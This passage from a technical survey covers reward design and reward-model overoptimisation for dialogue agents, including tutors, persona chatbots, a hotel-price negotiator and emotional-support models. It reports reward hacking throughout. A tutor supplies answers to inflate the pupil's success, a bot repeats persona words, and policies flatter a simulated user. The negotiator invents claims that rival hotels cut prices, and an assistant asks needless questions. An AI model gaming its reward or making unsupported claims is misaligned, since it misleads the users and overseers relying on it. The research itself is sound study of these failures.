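The policy was a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 already trained by imitation on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between tourists and clerks. Further training with PPO and a KL penalty raised the accuracy of a BERT-based listener from 79.7 to 87.8 per cent. The policy's BLEU score fell because its wording had moved away from the clerks'.

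The largest improvement was in asking where a taxi passenger was leaving from. The imitation-trained model asked "where are you departing from?", which the listener interpreted as a question about a train. After reward training, the model asked where the customer would like to be picked up, and the listener's success on this item rose from 14.5 to 90.4 per cent. Ohashi and Higashinaka point out that people wouldn't have misunderstood the original question, and they left tests with people for later work.

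They also wanted the policy to adapt to listeners with a small vocabulary or a noisy line. With a listener trained only on sentences in beginner's English, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 83.0 per cent, but the share of beginner's words in the policy's sentences rose only from 64.8 to 67.0 per cent. In the loudest simulated noise, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 54.2 per cent, but the word error rate fell only from 28.3 to 28.0 per cent. So most of the improvement probably came from phrases that this particular listener network labels correctly, and much less of it from simpler or clearer English.

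A classifier can also check whether a chatbot contradicts what it is supposed to know about itself. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used PersonaChat, a dataset in which people chat in character. Four or five facts define each character, such as "i 'm 40 years old". For every fact, a classifier estimated the probability that the reply entailed it and the probability that the reply contradicted it:

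consistency = average P(entails) − 2 × average P(contradicts)

For example, a character might be described by five facts, of which only the character's age is relevant to the reply. If the reply gives the right age and the classifier is 90 per cent sure that it entails that fact, the consistency score is 0.9/5, or 0.18. If the reply gives the wrong age and the classifier is equally sure of the contradiction, the score is −0.36.

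Training on this score alone failed. A policy whose character liked hunting answered "hi how are you doing?" with the word "hunting" repeated five times, and gave the same answer to the next question. Mesgar and colleagues therefore gave consistency a weight of 0.40 and added topical similarity to the previous message (0.16), fluency according to a language model (0.22) and a score for avoiding repeated words (0.22). The policy trained on consistency alone still scored far higher on the consistency measure, with 34.0 per cent of its reply-fact pairs labelled consistent, against 14.1 per cent for the balanced policy. The researchers chose the weights by comparing the policy's words with those of human replies, so the weight on consistency still depended on a similarity score.

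Seven judges then rated 100 replies from each model. The share they called consistent rose from 43.7 per cent with supervised training to 52.7 per cent with the four-part reward, and contradictions fell from 17.7 to 14.0 per cent. Plausibility rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. This is fair evidence that the reward improved consistency as intended, though the classifier missed many contradictions. It found them in only 1.8 per cent of the supervised model's reply-fact pairs. With at most five facts per character, that is no more than about 9 per cent of replies, half the share that the judges found in their smaller sample. Inferences that need common sense were a particular weakness. One character didn't believe in God and said that his wife had left him, yet the reward-trained policy wrote that he liked to go to church to sing with her.

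Classifiers suit content that someone can list in advance. A developer could check whether a tutor's reply is a question, or whether it contains 5/6, but neither check would show whether the question is helpful.

### Learning the reward from preferences

Teachers can often say which of two questions is better without being able to say why. A reward model learns from such choices by giving each reply a score s. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b, and training minimises the surprise at what they chose:

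P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

loss = −ln P(the chosen reply preferred to the rejected one)

Suppose the model scores the question about twelfths at 1.2 and "The answer is 5/6" at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives the question a 0.69 probability of being chosen. The loss is 0.37 if the teachers chose the question and 1.17 if they chose the answer. Each update raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice. That factor is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model learns more from the comparisons it gets wrong. A ranking can be split into pairs, so a labeller who ranks nine replies, as some did for InstructGPT, supplies 36 comparisons.

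The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the teachers' choices as well as any other pair with the same difference, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to ρ(y | x) × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β × ln [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so developers can replace the scores in the loss with this log-ratio expression and train the policy directly on pairs of replies. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps scoring new replies as the policy changes.

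Ramamurthy and colleagues compared a preference-trained reward with METEOR on the task of writing a sentence from a list of words. People preferred the preference-trained policy's sentences in 682 comparisons (53.7 per cent) and the METEOR-trained policy's in 587. If people had no preference and the judgements were independent, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it is small, and a single sentence with prescribed words leaves much less freedom than a conversation.

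A preference model also reflects the choices of people who judge how good a reply looks without seeing what a pupil does next. They may prefer a clear, complete solution to a hint that works. The model's errors can also become more serious when a policy is trained against it for a long time.

### Applying written criteria

A language model can act as a judge using criteria in its prompt, which developers can change without collecting new preferences. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined such a judge with a preference model and fixed rules. Their system calls hotels for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency, and tries to persuade them to lower their room prices. It has to follow a set procedure, distinguish the price guests see from the price the hotel receives, and avoid promises it can't keep.

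The preference model learnt from 6,632 examples, which language experts, business experts and human negotiators had prepared. It supplies the main score, s. The judge starts from zero and only deducts points. In the published prompt, pressing on with the price while the hotelier is upset costs 5 points, stepping outside the job (by offering to connect on WeChat, for instance) costs 20, and treating silence as consent costs 30. The fixed rules mostly search the text for patterns, including mixed languages, repeated phrases and internal terms such as "work-order". The method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), adds the judge's and the rules' points, limits the sum E to between −100 and 100, and uses it to scale the main score:

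total = s × (1 + E/100) if s is positive

total = s × (1 − E/100) if s is negative

With a 30-point deduction, a score of 2 becomes 1.4, and a score of −2 becomes −2.6. The scaling prevents the judge and the rules from overwhelming the preference model, but it also makes the size of a deduction depend on s. A reply with a score of 0.1 loses only 0.03 for treating silence as consent, and a reply with a score of 0 loses nothing. If the preference model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the position of zero is arbitrary, and so is the strength of every rule. The prompt also tells the judge to output zero if an earlier turn has already broken the criteria, so later mistakes in the same conversation receive no deduction.

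Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They had three experts agree on ratings for 30 conversations from real use and examine 45 conversations in which an earlier model had made mistakes.

| Training | Rating out of 5 | Conversations with an excellent reply | Earlier mistakes fixed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.80 | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 66.7% | 75.6% |

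The lead in excellent replies is 20 conversations to 13, so its size is uncertain. The evidence from clean fixes is stronger, at 34 of 45 against 20. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains to the reward because all the reinforcement-learning methods had the same training settings and budget. But GRPO also estimates advantages differently, so ordinary PPO is the closer comparison. PPO worsened both measures on the 30 conversations.

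They then tested REPO on 9,653 real conversations against Fliggy's existing system, which worked by recognising the hotelier's intent. The share of hotels that responded to the opening message rose from 46.7 to 58.9 per cent, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3 to 25.3 per cent, about the level of human negotiators. Few experiments in this field have such direct evidence. The test shows that the new system as a whole beat the old one. No other trained language model met the requirements for launch, so the test can't show how much the mixed reward contributed.

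Neither agreement nor the published criteria measure everything the designers say they want. The policy's instructions forbid it to invent information and specify that its only information is the target price and the current price. Yet in one reply that the paper presents as better than the human example, the policy tells a hotel for video-game players that several similar hotels nearby have already cut their prices. The published criteria do not penalise such unsupported claims. A reply that annotators preferred in the training data makes a similar claim, so the policy may well have learnt the tactic from people.

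When the team notices a fault, it adds a criterion or a rule and continues training. This is quick to do and easy to inspect, but it works only for faults that somebody notices.

### Scoring the outcome of a simulated conversation

All the rewards described so far score a reply as soon as the policy writes it. To reward a hint for helping the pupil, developers need the rest of the lesson, which they usually generate with a simulated user.

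In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to choose a strategy for each turn, without training the model that wrote the replies. The network chose from a list of 11 strategies for bargaining, 8 for emotional support or 5 for tutoring. In three separate roles, ChatGPT turned the strategy into a message, played the other speaker, and answered a multiple-choice question about whether the conversation had reached its goal. The program asked this question ten times and averaged the answers. Because training affected only the choice of strategy, it couldn't damage the grammar of the replies or teach ChatGPT new ways of saying things.

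Reward training raised the success rate from 73.1 to 84.6 per cent in emotional support, and from 79.7 to 84.1 per cent in teaching Italian translation, compared with imitation alone. The tests used the same simulator and judge as training, so the figures mainly show that the planner had learnt to succeed with ChatGPT.

The bargaining results show more clearly what the reward left out. The planner acted for the buyer, and its share of the gap between the two sides' target prices rose from 0.228 to 0.338, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The proportion of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 66.5 to 61.2 per cent, so the buyer's share among completed deals must have risen from about 0.34 to 0.55. The planner had learnt to bargain harder but lost more sellers, which is an improvement only if the buyer can easily find another seller.

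Later systems trained the model that writes the replies. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters to help a simulated pupil with mathematics problems. After up to 16 turns, the pupil attempts the problem several times with the conversation in view, and language-model judges check whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether it was helpful. The score is

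score = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0)

Suppose one tutor states the answer and the pupil copies it correctly every time, while another gives hints and the pupil succeeds half the time. With λ at 0, the first tutor scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.5. With λ at 0.75, the scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so training favours the hints.

The table compares tutors on 500 new problems. The gain is the change in the pupil's success rate, in percentage points. The teaching score comes from a reward model not used in training.

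| Tutor | Gain | Answer given away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |

With no penalty, the tutor got correct answers from the pupil in the easiest way, by supplying them. The penalty largely stopped this, and with λ at 0.5 the small tutor gave away fewer answers than GPT-4o, with nearly the same gain in the pupil's success rate. Raising λ did not always help, since the tutor gave the answer away in 18.4 per cent of conversations with λ at 1.0, more than with λ at 0.75. Using the judges' scores alone as the reward worked no better. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the pupil's success from a stricter version of the score, the tutor gave away only 3.4 per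 cent of answers but raised the pupil's success rate by just 7.6 points.

Even when the tutor doesn't leak the answer, the simulated pupil's success is weak evidence of learning, because the pupil solves the same problem immediately afterwards, while it can still read every hint, and its parameters never change. A teacher would want to know whether the pupil could add two different fractions a week later.

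### Dividing the credit among turns

Suppose the tutor's first message is a good question, its second is an unhelpful "Nearly!", and its third is a hint that leads the pupil to 5/6. The conversation gets one high score, and the algorithm has to determine which messages to reinforce.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran eight conversations about each problem, used GRPO to compare the final scores, and gave every token the tutor wrote in a conversation the same advantage. A tutor's "Nearly!" therefore gets as much credit as a hint in the same conversation, and the method needs many conversations to separate their effects. The update excluded the pupil's tokens because the policy hadn't chosen them.

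Deng and colleagues credited each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards and subtracted 0.1 for every turn that didn't reach the goal. If the conversation succeeded on the fourth turn with a reward of 1, the four turns' totals without discounting would be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The penalty encourages short conversations, but the totals don't identify the useful hint, because they depend on when a turn occurred and what followed, whether or not the turn caused it.

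A more direct method is to try different replies at the same point and simulate what follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, defined the reward for a reply m as

reward(m) = average score of the conversation over simulated continuations after m

If three continuations after the question about twelfths score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the question gets 0.8. If three continuations after "Nearly!" score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets 0.4. Both replies followed the same history, so the difference of 0.4 is an estimate of how much better the question was, given how the simulated pupil behaves. The method takes more computation because every candidate reply needs its own continuations. Wu and colleagues limited these to a few turns and judged that looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and computation.

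"CollabLLM" trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help with documents, code and mathematics, while GPT-4o-mini played the user. The reward combined task success with a judge's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length. For documents, task success was measured by BLEU similarity to an existing article, so the reward still depended partly on similarity to a reference text. The same model scored 35.0 when prompted to ask questions and 38.5 after training with PPO. On mathematics, PPO raised accuracy only from 12.5 to 13.0 per cent, while a version of DPO that kept generating new replies during training reached 16.5 per cent.

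Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with the original model, and people took 10.4 per cent less time. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 52.8 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3 per cent. But it answered unambiguous questions directly only 72.3 per cent of the time, down from 90.4 per cent, so it asked needless questions almost three times as often. One participant complained of having to repeat information. Although looking ahead had given the right turns more credit, the policy still generalised the habit of asking too widely.

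### Learning to please the simulator

A policy can only learn what works on the user it practises with. In the tutoring experiment, that user was a language model that solved each problem in between 1 and 60 per cent of attempts before any tutoring. The tutor could raise this success rate by prompting the model to work more carefully, or by restating the problem in a form that language models handle well. Neither would necessarily help a child who doesn't know what a common denominator is, but training rewards these gains just as much as gains from explanations that would help the child.

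*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent case of a reward that depends entirely on the simulator. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give emotional support to a simulated user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's answer. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. With PPO and an instruction to think before replying, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GRPO reached 72.0. Mathematics and coding scores hardly changed.

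Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because fixed reasoning steps produce each change in the simulated user's emotion. This makes the score easier to inspect than a bare number from a reward model, but it can't be verified the way a sum can, since nobody can check whether a person would have felt better. By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so a habit that raised the simulated user's emotion score but annoyed real people would have improved the results in both.

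The trained model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 when a more reserved version of the simulated user replaced the original in the test. Some drop was inevitable, because the reserved user is harder to please. But a model trained with the reserved user scored even lower with that same user, at 44.7, probably because a policy that rarely gets a good reaction has little to learn from. Making the simulator stricter is therefore not a reliable remedy.

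Training also made the model praise the user and express empathy much more often, while advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 for solutions to +5 for empathy, it moved from the solution side to +4.08. Without the instruction to think, models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", the same kind of safe reply that similarity rewards can favour. The emotion score doesn't measure whether more empathy and little advice suit someone with a practical problem.

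*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, calls the dependence on a believable simulated student the most overlooked problem in the field, because an exploitable simulator can reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Some researchers have responded by improving the simulator. *PEARL* (2026) uses a simulated student that separates what it understands from how it decides to respond. *StudentSim* (2026) trains one on records of real chess players. The tutor sees a real player's mistake and offers guidance, the simulated player chooses a new move, and a chess program measures the improvement. In a human evaluation, the resulting tutor did better on accuracy, guidance and personalisation than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, which supports the idea that a general assistant simulates a learner poorly. However, most conversations have no equivalent of a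 chess program that can grade any move. Rewards drawn from real users' reactions avoid the need for a simulator but have other risks.

### What the reference reply had supplied

A reward that doesn't compare replies to a reference can give a policy full credit for a good question that no teacher in the dataset asked. It can also credit a reply for its effect on later turns, which a comparison of wording can't do. The strongest results in this section come from the two systems tested on real people, the hotel negotiator and the writing assistant, and both were trained on rewards that measured more than wording.

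Rewarding similarity to a reference reply also encouraged good habits that nobody had to specify. Teachers write grammatical sentences, stay on the subject and seldom solve the whole problem for the pupil, so a policy that imitates their wording picks up some of these habits. Mesgar and colleagues had to add separate scores for fluency, relevance and repetition after their policy began repeating itself about hunting. The tutoring researchers had to add judges to stop the tutor from giving away the answer. The pupil's success in their experiment was arguably a more direct measure of teaching than BERTScore, but training on it alone tripled the rate at which the tutor gave the answer away.

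## When more reward stops meaning better dialogue

Overoptimisation, in which a policy gets worse while its reward keeps rising, has two main causes. Selecting replies for high reward favours those whose reward overstates their quality, so the policy seems to improve more than it does. Training also leads the policy to write replies unlike any the designers used to check the reward, and the quality of these replies can actually fall.

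### Selection and unfamiliar replies

Suppose the proxy reward for each of a tutor's replies is the reply's true quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. A high score can come from high quality, from a large positive error or from some of each, and on average the two contribute in proportion to their variances:

average quality of replies that score p = p × Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

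With equal variances this is p/2, so replies that score 2 have an average quality of 1. If the error had three times the variance of the quality, their average quality would be 0.5. The errors cancel out over all the replies the tutor might write, but not among the highest-scoring replies, which are the ones training reinforces.

Errors of this kind can't explain a decline in true quality, because p/2 still rises with p. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and drew the same conclusion. They found that true quality did eventually fall, and they attributed most of the fall to unfamiliar replies.

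They use length as an example. Suppose teachers rated a few thousand tutoring replies of one to four sentences, and the longer ones were better because they explained more. A reward model trained on those ratings may learn that longer is better, which is correct for replies of that size. Training then pushes the tutor towards ten-paragraph replies, a length no teacher rated. The score keeps rising even though the pupil stops reading. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Fixed formulas have the same problem, since the human ratings that supported BERTScore were of ordinary translations and captions.

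The causes are harder to separate in practice. Long replies might score well only because informative replies tend to be long. Padding a reply would then raise its score without improving it, even at a familiar length. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers agreed that only part of the selection effect separates cleanly and that "the rest is a bit blurry".

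### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Finding where quality starts to fall requires judging the policy at many stages of training, which is expensive to do with people. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to pick the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, set aside 10% of these choices for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

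They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy at all: the policy writes n replies to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept replies still have a different distribution from ordinary ones, and their KL divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 replies and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

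Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. These curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The gold score rises faster at first when a is larger, and it peaks and starts to fall earlier when b is larger.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
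|---|---|---|
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b − b ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is back to zero | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. If a is 1 and b is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.79, and by 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

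Gao and colleagues chose these curves because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, the value of a stayed about the same for every size of reward model, while b fell as the size increased. The position of the peak depends exponentially on b, so in the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score. A larger policy made little difference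 to the decline. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore be far past the peak for best-of-n sampling but well short of it for reinforcement learning. Some of this movement may not affect either score, as when a tutor starts to write "let us" instead of "let's".

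### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent this decline. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy stayed the same. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

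If this holds generally, the penalty's weight determines where on the curve training ends, and a developer still needs a measure of true quality to know whether that point is before or after the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) states more confidently that the KL term alone "has proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking", but it cites the same experiment, so the statement isn't independent confirmation.

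### What the gold model leaves out

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and a small proxy has similar difficulty capturing a large gold model's preferences. The gold model is still a reward model and has faults too. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score rose from the sponge's 0.23 to 0.90 but its gold score fell to −0.34, which is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge.

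The experiment can't detect faults that the gold model and the proxy share. If both overrate confident answers, for example, a policy will appear to improve as it becomes overconfident. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their method leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. For both reasons, quality as real people judge it could start to decline earlier than the curves indicate. The prompts were also single instructions, so while the curves are good evidence that quality rises and then falls, they are weak evidence about how many nats a tutoring or counselling model can safely move from its initial policy.

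### Finding the turning points on DailyDialog

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the same decline in conversation. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog with the two rewards Ramamurthy and colleagues had used, METEOR for wording and intent match for the type of reply.

They averaged six automatic measures that weren't part of the reward, instead of using human ratings. Three measured overlap with the human reply (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2), and three measured the variety of three-word sequences, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the longest reply. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and gave the two groups equal weight. They say they chose measures for which overoptimisation would occur and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a method prevents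 a decline, but not how soon people would notice one.

They first trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent match alone, without a KL penalty, and repeated each experiment five times. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They use the term "proxy point" for the reward value at which the score starts to fall.

A developer who wants to use both rewards can't simply combine the two turning points. Suppose m and i are the gains on the two rewards, and

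quality = m + i − m² − i² − mi

The last term represents a fault that both rewards encourage, such as bland wording. If training raises only m, the slope is 1 − 2m and quality peaks at 0.25 when m is 0.5. The same is true of i. But raising both to 0.5 also gives a quality of 0.25, so the second reward adds nothing. Quality is highest, at 0.33, when m and i are each one third. These numbers are invented, but they show why a safe amount of one reward depends on the amount of the other.

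To find the joint turning point, Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation score from all ten runs against METEOR and intent match. They fitted a smooth surface to the points, ignored regions with little data, and took the surface's highest point. This point differed from the pair of turning points found separately for each metric. It was a prediction, because no run had necessarily reached that combination of values. Their experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent match.

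### Holding training at the turning point

Ordinary PPO keeps increasing a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues instead used each reward's turning point as its target. Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring METEOR and intent match to equal their targets. Without this requirement, the policy could minimise its distance by not changing at all.

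The method gives each reward a multiplier, and training adjusts the multipliers along with the policy. If METEOR is below 0.23, its multiplier rises and METEOR counts for more in the next update. If METEOR is above 0.23, its multiplier falls. The program converts each multiplier to a weight f between −1 and 1 and calculates the advantage of each token as

A = (2 − f₁ − f₂) × A_KL + f₁ × A_METEOR + f₂ × A_intent

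Here A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference model. Suppose METEOR has been above its target for some time, so that f₁ has fallen to −0.2, while intent match is still too low and f₂ is 0.5. The three advantages then have weights 1.7, −0.2 and 0.5. Because METEOR's weight is negative, training makes tokens that raise METEOR less likely, which brings the score back down.

A related method, μ-PPO, requires each reward to reach at least its target. Its weights can't go below zero, so once a reward reaches its target, the method stops pushing it up but never pushes it down. All-PPO maximises the rewards in the usual way, under the constraint that none exceeds its target. PPO-SAT uses fixed weights and penalises the squared distance from each target.

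ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO and the other two methods, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. With μ-PPO, intent match kept rising past its target, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept the rewards below their limits but trained less stably. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as they had tuned them for, ξ-PPO's evaluation score held up better. That is a practical advantage, because fixed weights suit only one length of training.

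Lowering the targets by 10 per cent gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and raising them by 10 per cent took training past the useful range. The joint turning point worked better than the two separate ones.

Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's weights, the same number they had used to find the turning points, so the comparison of methods is reasonably fair. But they set the targets with the same evaluation score they later used to judge the results. The experiment shows that constraints can keep a policy at the point where a chosen measure is highest, but it leaves open whether people would prefer that policy's conversation.

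Finding the targets took most of the computation, so the researchers also tried adjusting them during a single run. This version trained towards several pairs of targets, measured the evaluation score at each, and repeatedly replaced the worst pair with a more promising one. It performed well with 256,000 training steps, while ξ-PPO used about 1.4 million, including its preliminary runs. However, the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

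Later papers apply the idea of a target to other rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the constrained method to a single learned reward model and locates the turning point with a gold model. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler scheme for a role-playing model. A reply earns 1 if it passes all three checks, on format, length and novelty, and 0 otherwise. Once a reply passes, making it more novel earns no further reward. The policy could still learn to pass in unintended ways, for instance by using strange wording that counts as novel.

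### Why the dataset had seemed hard to hack

Ramamurthy and colleagues had judged that policies couldn't easily hack the reward on DailyDialog. Moskovitz and colleagues' results contradict this less than they seem to, partly because the earlier policies had barely reached the turning point. With PPO and a KL penalty, the earlier policy scored 0.221 on METEOR and 0.474 on intent match, just below the targets of 0.23 and 0.48 that Moskovitz and colleagues later used. Both teams trained for 100 rounds, but Moskovitz and colleagues had to remove the penalty and train on one reward at a time to find the decline.

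The two teams also looked for different things. Human ratings of coherence gave no sign that the earlier policy had exploited a flaw, but a policy can also overoptimise by gradually losing variety. Half of the later evaluation score measured variety and length, and the earlier PPO policy had already lost some variety. DailyDialog may well be easy to overoptimise even if it is hard to hack.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

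If a reward model fails on unfamiliar replies, developers can collect judgements of those replies and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the constants a and b stay the same. Each round gains (d/k) × [a − b ln(d/k)], so the total is

R = d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

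The extra gain from repeated rounds is b × d × ln k. In the earlier example, where a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, the first round gains 1.79. The second round adds 1.24, and the third and fourth together add another 1.24. Retraining doesn't change a, so it doesn't remove the errors that come from selection.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds without those assumptions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy with PPO.

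Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances for every method of combining the preference data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly as the formula predicts, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The average proxy and gold scores also moved closer together, but the distributions of the two scores diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

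Keeping the preferences from every round worked best, probably in part because the fourth reward model could learn from four times as many pairs of replies as the first. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when each had 160 million parameters.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety: a policy that nearly always writes the same reply leaves the new reward model few different replies to compare. Policies that started from a blend of old and new parameters improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover. A better reward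 model may therefore not help a tutor whose policy has already stopped asking questions.

These were small models answering single instructions, with a gold model as the judge. In dialogue, each round would need new judgements of whole conversations, which cost more. Developers can't retrain a fixed formula such as BERTScore on new preferences, so they would have to collect more reference replies or add another reward. Much of the field still relies on the original measurement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues for the rise and fall of quality, draws the curve only schematically, and advises developers to evaluate the final system with human judgements they haven't used in training.

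### Rare replies with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the reward contains errors. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) Their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

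e^(tx) × P(value > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

A normal distribution is light-tailed. One in which P(value > x) is 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

Suppose a tutor's rewards have that 1/x³ tail because of errors in the reward model. Under the reference model, one reply in 10^15 scores above 100,000. A policy could write such a reply once in every 10,000 replies and otherwise behave exactly as before. Those replies would score 150,000 on average, so the policy's average reward would rise by about 15. Its KL divergence would be only 0.0024 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly affect the policy. Pupils would get the same teaching, apart from an occasional strange reply. If the policy used even rarer, higher-scoring replies, it could get the same gain with less divergence. With an exponential tail, where P(value > x) is e^(−x), the same gain would require a divergence of about 15 nats, however rare the replies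 were.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, such policies exist with arbitrarily high reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They did not prove that training would find these policies, and they think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

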